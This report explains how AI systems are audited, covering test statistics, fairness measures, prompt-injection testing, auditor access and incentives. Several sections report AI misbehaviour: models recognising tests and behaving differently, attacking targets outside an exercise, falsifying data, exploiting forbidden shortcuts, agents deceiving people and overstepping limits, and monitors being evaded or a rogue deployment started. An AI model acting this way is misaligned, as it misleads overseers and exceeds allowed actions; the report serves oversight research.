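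That calculation treats every question as independent. If the developer wrote ten questions about each of 100 leaflets, a model that misreads one leaflet will probably get several answers wrong, so the 1,000 questions carry less information than 1,000 independent ones would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends "clustered" standard errors to account for such groups. Drawing on his work, *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for analysing test results, reports that clustered errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. Tripling the error here would widen the interval to 84–96%, and a rival model that scored 93% might be no better.

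The usual formula also fails on small tests, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model answers all 50 questions correctly, the formula gives a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the auditor can be certain the model never makes a mistake.

When a model passes every trial in a test, an auditor can use the "rule of three" to estimate how high its true failure rate could still be. A model with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row. The auditor finds the failure rate at which that chance is only 5%, which is close to 3/*n* for small rates. After 50 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 6%.

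If an auditor tests a model in 3,000 conversations and gets no dangerous answers, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be about 0.1%. Over 100 million similar conversations, that rate would produce 100,000 dangerous answers. The actual number may be lower, but the test cannot rule out that many. To lower the highest plausible rate to one in a million, the auditor would need three million conversations in a row without a dangerous answer.

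Some developers now run tests large enough to measure rare failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to models. An AI monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. It flagged 34 tasks for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and 73 for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% ranges for the share of tasks flagged are roughly 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol, so chance probably does not explain the difference. The true rates of misbehaviour are less certain, because one AI model simulated the tools and another judged the behaviour. OpenAI also warns that tasks set by its staff are a poor guide to what customers will see.

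### What a confidence interval leaves out

A confidence interval for a test score accounts only for random variation in which questions were chosen. If the questions don't measure what the test is meant to measure, adding more of them narrows the interval but leaves the score misleading.

One cause of inflated scores is contamination, meaning the model saw the test questions during training. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 200 of 1,000 questions and can answer 70% of the rest. It scores 76%, but would get only 70% of new questions right. The best defence is to write questions after training ends, as OpenAI did for two tests of whether Astra respects restrictions.

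The scoring rule can also determine which model ranks higher. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, grades answers against a list of criteria, and longer answers have more chances to meet them. On the raw scores, the older GPT-5.5 led Astra by 58.4 to 56.9. After a deduction for length, Astra led by 58.3 to 56.5. A pharmacy that wants short answers might prefer the second ranking, but a buyer who saw only one ranking would not know that the order depended on the deduction. OpenAI also corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the test.

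Sometimes it is unclear which system a score describes. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's safeguards stopped some test questions from reaching Claude Fable 5. In the company's own apps, an older model answered those questions, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Testers who used the programming interface got a refusal, and they could either count it as a failure or send the question to the older model. Two testers could therefore publish different scores for "Claude Fable 5" without either making a mistake.

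An audit report should name the version, settings and safeguards it covers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system. They propose that each finding state its assumptions and expire when any of them no longer holds.

Test cases may also be harder or easier than real use. OpenAI built one set of safety tests from conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, so models fail more often on these tests than in ordinary use. Multiplying the test failure rate by the number of real conversations would therefore overstate the number of failures. Such a set is better for comparing two models than for predicting how much harm either will do.

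### Three definitions of fairness that conflict

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) lists six definitions of fairness. Three of the most common are easy to state for a tool that selects job applicants.

Selection-rate parity requires the tool to select the same share of each group. Equal error rates require it to reject the same share of qualified people in each group, and to select the same share of unqualified people in each. Calibration requires people with the same score to be equally likely to be qualified, so if 80% of the men who score 8 out of 10 are qualified, 80% of the women who score 8 are too. For a tool that only answers yes or no, the nearest equivalent is that the same share of the people it selects are qualified in each group.

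As a rule of thumb, American regulators may look more closely for discrimination if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If a tool selects 60% of group A and 45% of group B, the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

Sample size also matters. With 200 applicants in each group, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 in each, the tool has selected 12 from group A and 9 from group B, and one more selection from group B would raise the ratio to 0.83, enough for the tool to pass.

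Even a tool that makes no mistakes can have a low ratio. Suppose groups A and B have 100 applicants each, and the base rate, the share who are qualified, is 60% in group A and 45% in group B. The table compares a perfect tool with a fallible one that selects 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified people in both groups.

| Tool | Group | Qualified people selected | Unqualified people selected | Selection rate | Share of those selected who are qualified |
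|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | A | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60% | 100% |
| Perfect | B | 45 of 45 | 0 of 55 | 45% | 100% |
| Fallible | A | 48 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 56% | 86% |
| Fallible | B | 36 of 45 | 11 of 55 | 47% | 77% |

The perfect tool fails the four-fifths test, while the fallible one passes with a ratio of 0.84. The fallible tool has equal error rates across groups but is not calibrated, because a "yes" is less reliable for group B. The employer could correct this by requiring stronger evidence from group B, but the tool would then reject more of that group's qualified applicants. When base rates differ, no tool that makes mistakes can have both equal error rates and calibration.

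This conflict is behind a dispute over COMPAS, a system that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica audited it in 2016 and reported racial bias, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have received high-risk scores. The system's maker replied that a given score meant much the same risk for both groups, which is compatible with ProPublica's finding.

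An auditor therefore has to state which definition of fairness the audit used and why, rather than just certify that a tool is fair. Measuring error rates and calibration also requires knowing who was really qualified. If that information comes from past managers' ratings, a tool can reproduce the managers' prejudices and still pass both tests.

### Changing only the name

Developers of language models rarely have the hiring records that these measures require. A name-swap test, like the earlier one on 5,000 job applications, works without them. The qualifications are identical, so a difference in base rates cannot explain a difference in the answers. Economists have tested employers this way for decades. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* changed the user's name rather than an applicant's. It covered 66 tasks and six models, but mostly in English and for only two genders and four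 racial or ethnic groups.

Recent studies have reached different conclusions about which groups models favour. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of invented applicants for real job advertisements. The applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name, and the model answered yes or no to offering a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and seven significantly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, even after a correction for testing many models. On gender, the 2023 model favoured men, while most later ones favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model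 from the earlier generation.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear bias in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants one at a time, answered yes or no, or ranked four at once. They planned 36 comparisons between groups. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of these would look significant even if no model were biased, so they used a stricter threshold, which none of the 36 comparisons met.

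A result like that could simply mean that the test was too weak. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to some of the data. Their method recovered the large ones but could not reliably detect the smallest. They also found that the first applicant in a list gained about a tenth of a place, an effect at least as large as any they measured for a racial group. A developer could reduce that effect by shuffling the list.

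The study took its applicants from a public test set, *AgentFairBench* (2026), and shares that set's weaknesses. A clinician who reviewed the medical cases objected that triage sets priorities and does not turn patients away, so a yes-or-no decision does not match the work. The triage results therefore deserve less weight than the hiring results.

Job applications reveal who someone is through more than a name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history, education and skills the same but varying the name and title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording. One applicant appeared both as Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" people manager, and as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" lead. Five mostly older models, each playing two kinds of recruiter, estimated salaries. All of them gave men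 higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

Much of that gap came from the wording of the descriptions. Keita and colleagues repeated the test on 300 résumés with four of the models, using the same descriptions for men and women. The name, title and pronouns still raised the estimates for men in three of the models when they were told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they were told to act as a senior expert. Where the effect was clear, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, so a test that changed only the name would have missed the rest.

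*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares several ways of signalling the same identity, including dialect and explicit statements. In 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender, an audit using only one of these signals would have reached a different conclusion about the direction of bias than audits using most of the others. Employers also cannot solve the problem of bias by deleting names from résumés. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence from nine models that the remaining text can still reveal who the applicant is.

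These results can be reconciled, because one model could select more women for interviews and still suggest lower salaries for them. An auditor who runs a name-swap test can fairly claim that a model's answers differed by less than a stated amount on one task and with a particular set of names. The auditor also needs to test many names, because the quirks of a few could be mistaken for an effect of the whole group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which tests résumé summaries, uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight groups.

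### Secure companies and secure models

Security can mean preventing thieves from stealing a developer's data and models, or preventing users from making the models do harm. A company can succeed at one and fail at the other, so Brundage and colleagues treat information security and misuse as separate audit categories.

An auditor of the company's own systems checks who can access the model weights, whether employees lose access when they leave, and whether a log records every copy. Suppose 400 accounts can open the weights, and the auditor examines 25 at random and finds a good reason for each to have access. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, up to about 11% of the accounts could still be unjustified. Because the weights are so valuable and a thief needs only one account, the auditor should check all 400.

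Developers often show customers two documents about their security. A SOC 2 report comes from an accounting firm, which checks a company's controls against criteria written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report is stronger because the firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. An ISO 27001 certificate, issued by an outside body, confirms that a company has a system for managing information security risks. It is normally valid for three years, with yearly checks.

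For both documents, the company largely decides which systems the auditor examines. A SOC 2 report might cover the service that customers use but leave out the research computers that hold an unreleased model. A customer should read the scope, the dates and any failures the auditor recorded. Neither document shows that the weights are safe from a determined government, and neither audit tests whether the model will help someone make a weapon.

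To test security, testers attack the model. They try to persuade it to do things it would normally refuse (jailbreaking), or hide instructions in a web page or email that it will read (prompt injection). OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions in its internal tests, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. Gray Swan, an outside security company, tested Astra with some of its safeguards on. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the earlier model.

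An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attack has a 0.21% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. After 1,000 attempts the chance is 88%. Real attempts are not independent, because good attackers learn from their failures and poor ones repeat them. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts and the attacker's skill.

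The tester should also say whether the developer's filters were on. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without them to measure the model alone, but customers use the model with the filters on. A model could score perfectly by refusing every request, so the tester should also report how often it refuses harmless ones.

An average over a random sample of prompts is also less informative about security than about performance, because attackers search for the weakest point, while customers ask whatever they happen to need. A model that resists every known attack may fail against the first new one. In one test, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training. This is a sensible check, but people may still think of attacks that neither model would generate.

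### When the model recognises the test

All these measurements assume that the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each of the three companies' families did best. The question itself may have prompted suspicion, so Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted.

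Suppose a model passes a developer's safety test if it behaves unsafely in fewer than 1% of 1,000 conversations. It recognises 800 of them as tests and behaves safely in all 800. In the other 200, it behaves unsafely eight times. Its measured rate is 0.8%, so it passes, but its rate in real use could be around 4%. The model would fail if the auditor could somehow identify those 200 conversations and count only them, though with so few conversations the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

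Researchers have not established that current models exploit tests to this extent. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested much more often than earlier models, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. Still, evaluators have begun to discount their own results. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often showed that it recognised them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment for the same reason.

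OpenAI's tests of Astra show how hard such results are to interpret. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking exercises with a forbidden shortcut available. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to exploit the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra did so in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the set-up was easy to recognise, since Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half the runs. OpenAI says this reasoning was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, which is not the same as recognising the trap. But it also advises treating tests in which a model reasons about its grading much like contaminated tests, and it accepts that Astra's result here proves little about other settings.

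Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, did find failures in a related test. It gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute does not know how much of this behaviour occurred because Astra suspected a simulation. Recognising a test could make a model look worse, not just better, if the model concludes that its actions will have no real consequences.

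Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test. Across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo, which had three days for its work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. A developer can therefore have a result below its pass mark that its evaluator does not consider substantial evidence of alignment.

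Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, an AI judge was asked to pick the real record from a pair and chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which Astra's or Sol's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Excluding those tasks makes the comparison more convincing, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

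Auditors also have no reliable way to measure how often models recognise tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to choose a request's purpose from a list, the models labelled 70% of disguised fairness tests as fairness tests, but also 74% of requests that did not test fairness. When the models answered in their own words, they identified only 2% of the disguised tests. An auditor who discarded every test that a model claimed to recognise could therefore lose nearly three-quarters of the data or almost none, depending on how the question was worded. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that different kinds of awareness affect behaviour differently, so even an accurate overall recognition rate would not show how to correct a score.

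A pass mark is still useful for catching models that fail, because a developer should not dismiss unsafe behaviour just because the model identified the situation as a test. A pass is weaker evidence, but the auditor can strengthen it by checking, after release, whether the failure rate in real conversations matches the rate in the tests. Only the developer and its customers hold those records, so an outside auditor needs their permission to make the comparison.

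## How an outside audit works

An outside auditor needs access to the model's inner workings and the developer's documents and staff, as well as to real conversations. The developer controls all of these, so the two sides have to agree on what the auditor may see.

An audit, in the strict sense, checks a company or product against criteria fixed in advance and reports whether it meets them. An evaluation measures something, such as how often a model can break into a computer, without necessarily judging whether the result is acceptable. In a red-team exercise, testers attack a model or company as an adversary would. A certificate is a formal statement that a company has met a standard, usually after an audit. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), the standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets out who may audit and certify a company's system for managing AI.

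An audit can use evaluations and red-team exercises as evidence. For example, if a developer's safety framework requires a hacking test before each release, the test is an evaluation, and an audit checks that staff ran it properly and acted on the result.

Much published work called auditing does not meet this definition. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of whole AI systems and found that most had no independent outside auditor. More than half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was meant to be. The review concludes that these audits are more like evaluations.

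### From scope to follow-up

Suppose a developer says that its filters block help with biological weapons in every product built on its model, and asks an outside auditor to check. The stages of the audit in this example largely follow the proposals of Brundage and colleagues.

They first agree on the scope. If the auditor examines only the public chat app, she may correctly find that its filters work and never learn that a version for contractors has none. She should therefore ask for a list of every version in use, including those that only staff can reach. A narrow scope can also limit an inquiry after an incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the outside investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

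The auditor then sets the criteria. "Block" is too vague to test, so she might require the filters to run on 99.9% of conversations in each product and to stop 95% of a set of dangerous requests. Criteria can come from laws, technical standards or the developer's own framework. No widely accepted set is detailed enough for frontier models, so she has to write some herself. She should record them before she sees any results.

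The access agreement states which systems, documents and staff the auditor may consult, how long she has, and how she must protect secrets. It should let her choose her own methods and forbid the developer from keeping her test questions or training on them. She can plant distinctive strings of text in the questions to help her detect later whether a model was trained on them.

The auditor sends dangerous requests through each product and compares the filter's logs with the record of all traffic. She repeats some of the developer's tests, interviews engineers about what they do in practice, and confirms that the model she tested is the one customers use. If the developer withholds a record without good reason, she should count that against the developer, as financial auditors do.

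She then sends the developer her draft findings, which include the missing filters. The developer can point out factual errors or supply evidence she overlooked, but should not be able to rewrite her conclusions. The final record includes any objections and how she dealt with them. The board receives the full report, and the public may get a summary that she has confirmed is fair. Both should state what she left out of the audit and why.

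Finally, the auditor checks the developer's fixes. The evaluator METR did something similar with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version dated 11 February, then a revised one received on 3 March, and published both reviews with an account of the differences. It promised another update if the public version changed in ways that affected its opinion. METR made the same promise when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report.

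### What different kinds of access can support

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access, which auditors can combine. The table adds access to unreleased models, and its example findings are invented.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Finding it could support | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
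| Queries only (black-box) | Send requests and read the answers | "The model gave dangerous help in 12 of 500 attempts" | Failures that the test requests do not trigger |
| Model internals (partial access is grey-box, full access white-box) | Inspect the model's calculations, use them to design attacks, retrain the model | "Retraining the model on dangerous examples did not reveal the ability we looked for" | Bad decisions by the company; other models |
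| Documents and staff (outside-the-box) | Read training records and internal test results, interview employees | "Staff ran the required tests before release" | Records that the company withholds |
| Unreleased models | Test versions that only staff use, or versions without safeguards | "The internal model can complete this attack when its safeguards are off" | Models that the company does not disclose |

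Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough to audit a model, partly because nobody can try every possible input. Queries can therefore show that a failure exists but cannot rule one out. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

An auditor who can see inside the model can search for failures more efficiently by calculating which changes to a request push the model towards a bad answer. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by designing them on open models, whose internals they could inspect, and then trying them on the closed ones. Retraining can also bring back abilities that safety training suppressed, sometimes after only a few harmful examples.

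Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model adjusts its answers to match users' political views. Queries alone only let her look for this in the answers, but with access to internals she can test whether the model's calculations represent the user's politics at all. If they do not, she has stronger evidence that the model is not adjusting its answers to match them. Casper and colleagues accept that methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect.

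Google took the opposite view when it lobbied the European Union in 2021. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a position between the two. It treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit, but notes that queries show how the actual system behaves, work on any kind of model and put fewer secrets at risk.

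Goyal and colleagues tested how much extra access to a model helps in three auditing tasks. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how much data it had and how much of the model it could see. The first task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups. The amount of data and the auditor's size mattered more than access, as one would expect, because the model's outputs already contain the information needed.

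In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no answer did no better than guessing, with a score of 0.50 where 1 is perfect. Access to all the model's internals raised the average score to roughly 0.7, which still left many swaps undetected.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to internal layers, the auditors scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they scored 0.98. But even auditors with the most data and full access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on.

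These results support Casper and colleagues more on detecting deception than on measuring averages such as a fairness gap. The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs, so the exact figures may not hold for a large language model.

Short deadlines also limit what an auditor can find. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they often find only obvious weaknesses.

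Developers resist deeper access mainly because they fear leaks, and attackers do target auditors. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and, in a separate incident, probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An auditor can avoid copying the model by running her analysis on the developer's own servers or working in a secure room at its offices.

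### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because its products can be safe while a model used only by staff is risky. Their audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft or tampering, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. The audits would not cover broader changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

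The auditor would study the company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware records can expose a training run the company has not mentioned, because the company has to account for the computing time.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much a reader can rely on the auditor's conclusion. They do not measure safety, so an audit at a higher level could show with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The costs are rough estimates.

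| Level | Length and access | What a favourable result lets a reader conclude | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, some internal documents | The auditor found no glaring problems in one system, assuming the company's statements are true | Other systems; abilities that take skill to draw out; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
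| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, decision records, interviews across the company | The company did what its policies say in the areas checked | Problems in unchecked areas; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | The conclusion is very likely true for the whole company, with no major hidden training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
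| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. An AAL-2 audit would cost at least as much as the maximum fine for a first violation of the American state laws, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for one.

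Several of the authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for audits. Developers have described a smaller role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments can complement internal teams' work "where appropriate" by confirming safety claims and adding expertise.

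### METR's assessment of four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how an outside assessment of whole companies can work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

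Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was advancing. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which confidential details it could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

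METR organised its evidence by means, motive and opportunity:

- **Means.** METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack its own infrastructure. Agents could complete some software projects that take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth.
- **Motive.** METR studied incidents, including some that companies had reported privately. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the task or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.
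- **Opportunity.** A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. The best models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR judged that they would find it very hard to beat the monitors.

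METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Strictly speaking, this was a risk assessment and not an audit, since METR did not check the companies against a set standard. It falls somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. It covered several companies and their internal models but partly relied on statements METR could not fully check, such as assurances that the companies had not deliberately trained models to make their reasoning look readable.

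The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Until they approved the use of their confidential information, they could withdraw without METR disclosing it, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and left. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but these omissions make the report more useful for judging the industry's overall risk than for judging which company is the most careful.

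### Missing standards, scarce auditors and outdated findings

Experts strongly supported outside audits before anyone tried them on this scale. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce risk. Between 62% and 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that outside audits before release would be effective, and 98% thought them technically feasible. But only about 8% of the experts worked in industry, and they were asked to assume that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee it. The results are therefore weak evidence about voluntary audits.

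Standards for outside audits are only beginning to appear. The AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the standard does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, has published a best-practice document. Conditions for a good evaluation do not establish how safe a model has to be. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that without agreed procedures for security audits, regulators cannot check compliance and companies cannot demonstrate it.

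Few organisations can do this work. Between March and early November 2026, METR published the Frontier Risk Report, four reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments, two evaluations of models before release and two attempts to defeat companies' monitoring systems. If METR overlooks the same problem as the developers, few others could notice it. Demand for audits will grow when Illinois starts requiring them yearly in 2028.

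The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes checks on AI as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines the case for turning auditing into a profession. Britain has since published a plan to do so. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, training academics to join audit teams, and creating a body to inspect the auditors' work, modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors. Accreditation could keep out unqualified firms, but strict entry rules would at first worsen the shortage of auditors.

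Audit findings can go out of date before they are published. METR published its report on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment period ended. That is more than half the usual gap between major model releases. METR wants to repeat its assessment periodically instead of tying it to releases, and has tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review decisions after a release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change at any time. For the monitoring, they would need to keep their access to the developer's systems after delivering their report.

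## Who controls the auditor: payment, access and the right to publish

A developer chooses its own outside auditor and can decline to invite her back. If she reports a serious fault, she may lose the client to a more lenient rival. Even without a bribe, that risk may lead her to pick an easier test, accept a weak explanation or leave a doubtful finding out of the summary.

Refusing payment removes only part of an auditor's conflict of interest. METR, the non-profit that assessed four developers in early 2026, takes no fees from AI companies, but it cannot study their unreleased models without their permission.

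### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who must visit three times a year, measure emissions and send the results to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

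Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another system. All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part for two years. Half of them, chosen at random, moved to a system with four changes:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor picked for it at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
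3. Staff from an independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of such a "back-check" was 20%.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

If each audit visit independently had a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who invented the results of ten visits would have an 89% chance of being checked at least once.

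Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that emissions were within the legal limit in 29% of cases, often with readings just below it. Under the new system, the rate was about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts.

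Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they could not isolate the effect of each one, though non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Under the old system, auditors could already serve one plant only for a limited time and risked being struck off, so those rules were evidently not enough without better incentives.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, though the conflict of interest probably does. They cite research comparing two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

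The remedy is harder to copy for AI. Pollution is a physical quantity with a legal limit, and a second team can measure it again two weeks later. AI evaluators often have to interpret ambiguous evidence, and anyone who rechecks their work needs the same confidential access. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, but a voluntary audit has no such power behind it. Random assignment works best with many auditors, and only a few organisations can assess a frontier developer. The experiment gives good reason to think that AI auditors would respond to who pays and checks them, but less reason to think that developers would respond as the plants did.

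### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. People who work inside a developer on these terms are called embedded evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

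On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR this access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team received company equipment and workspace, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, on narrower terms.

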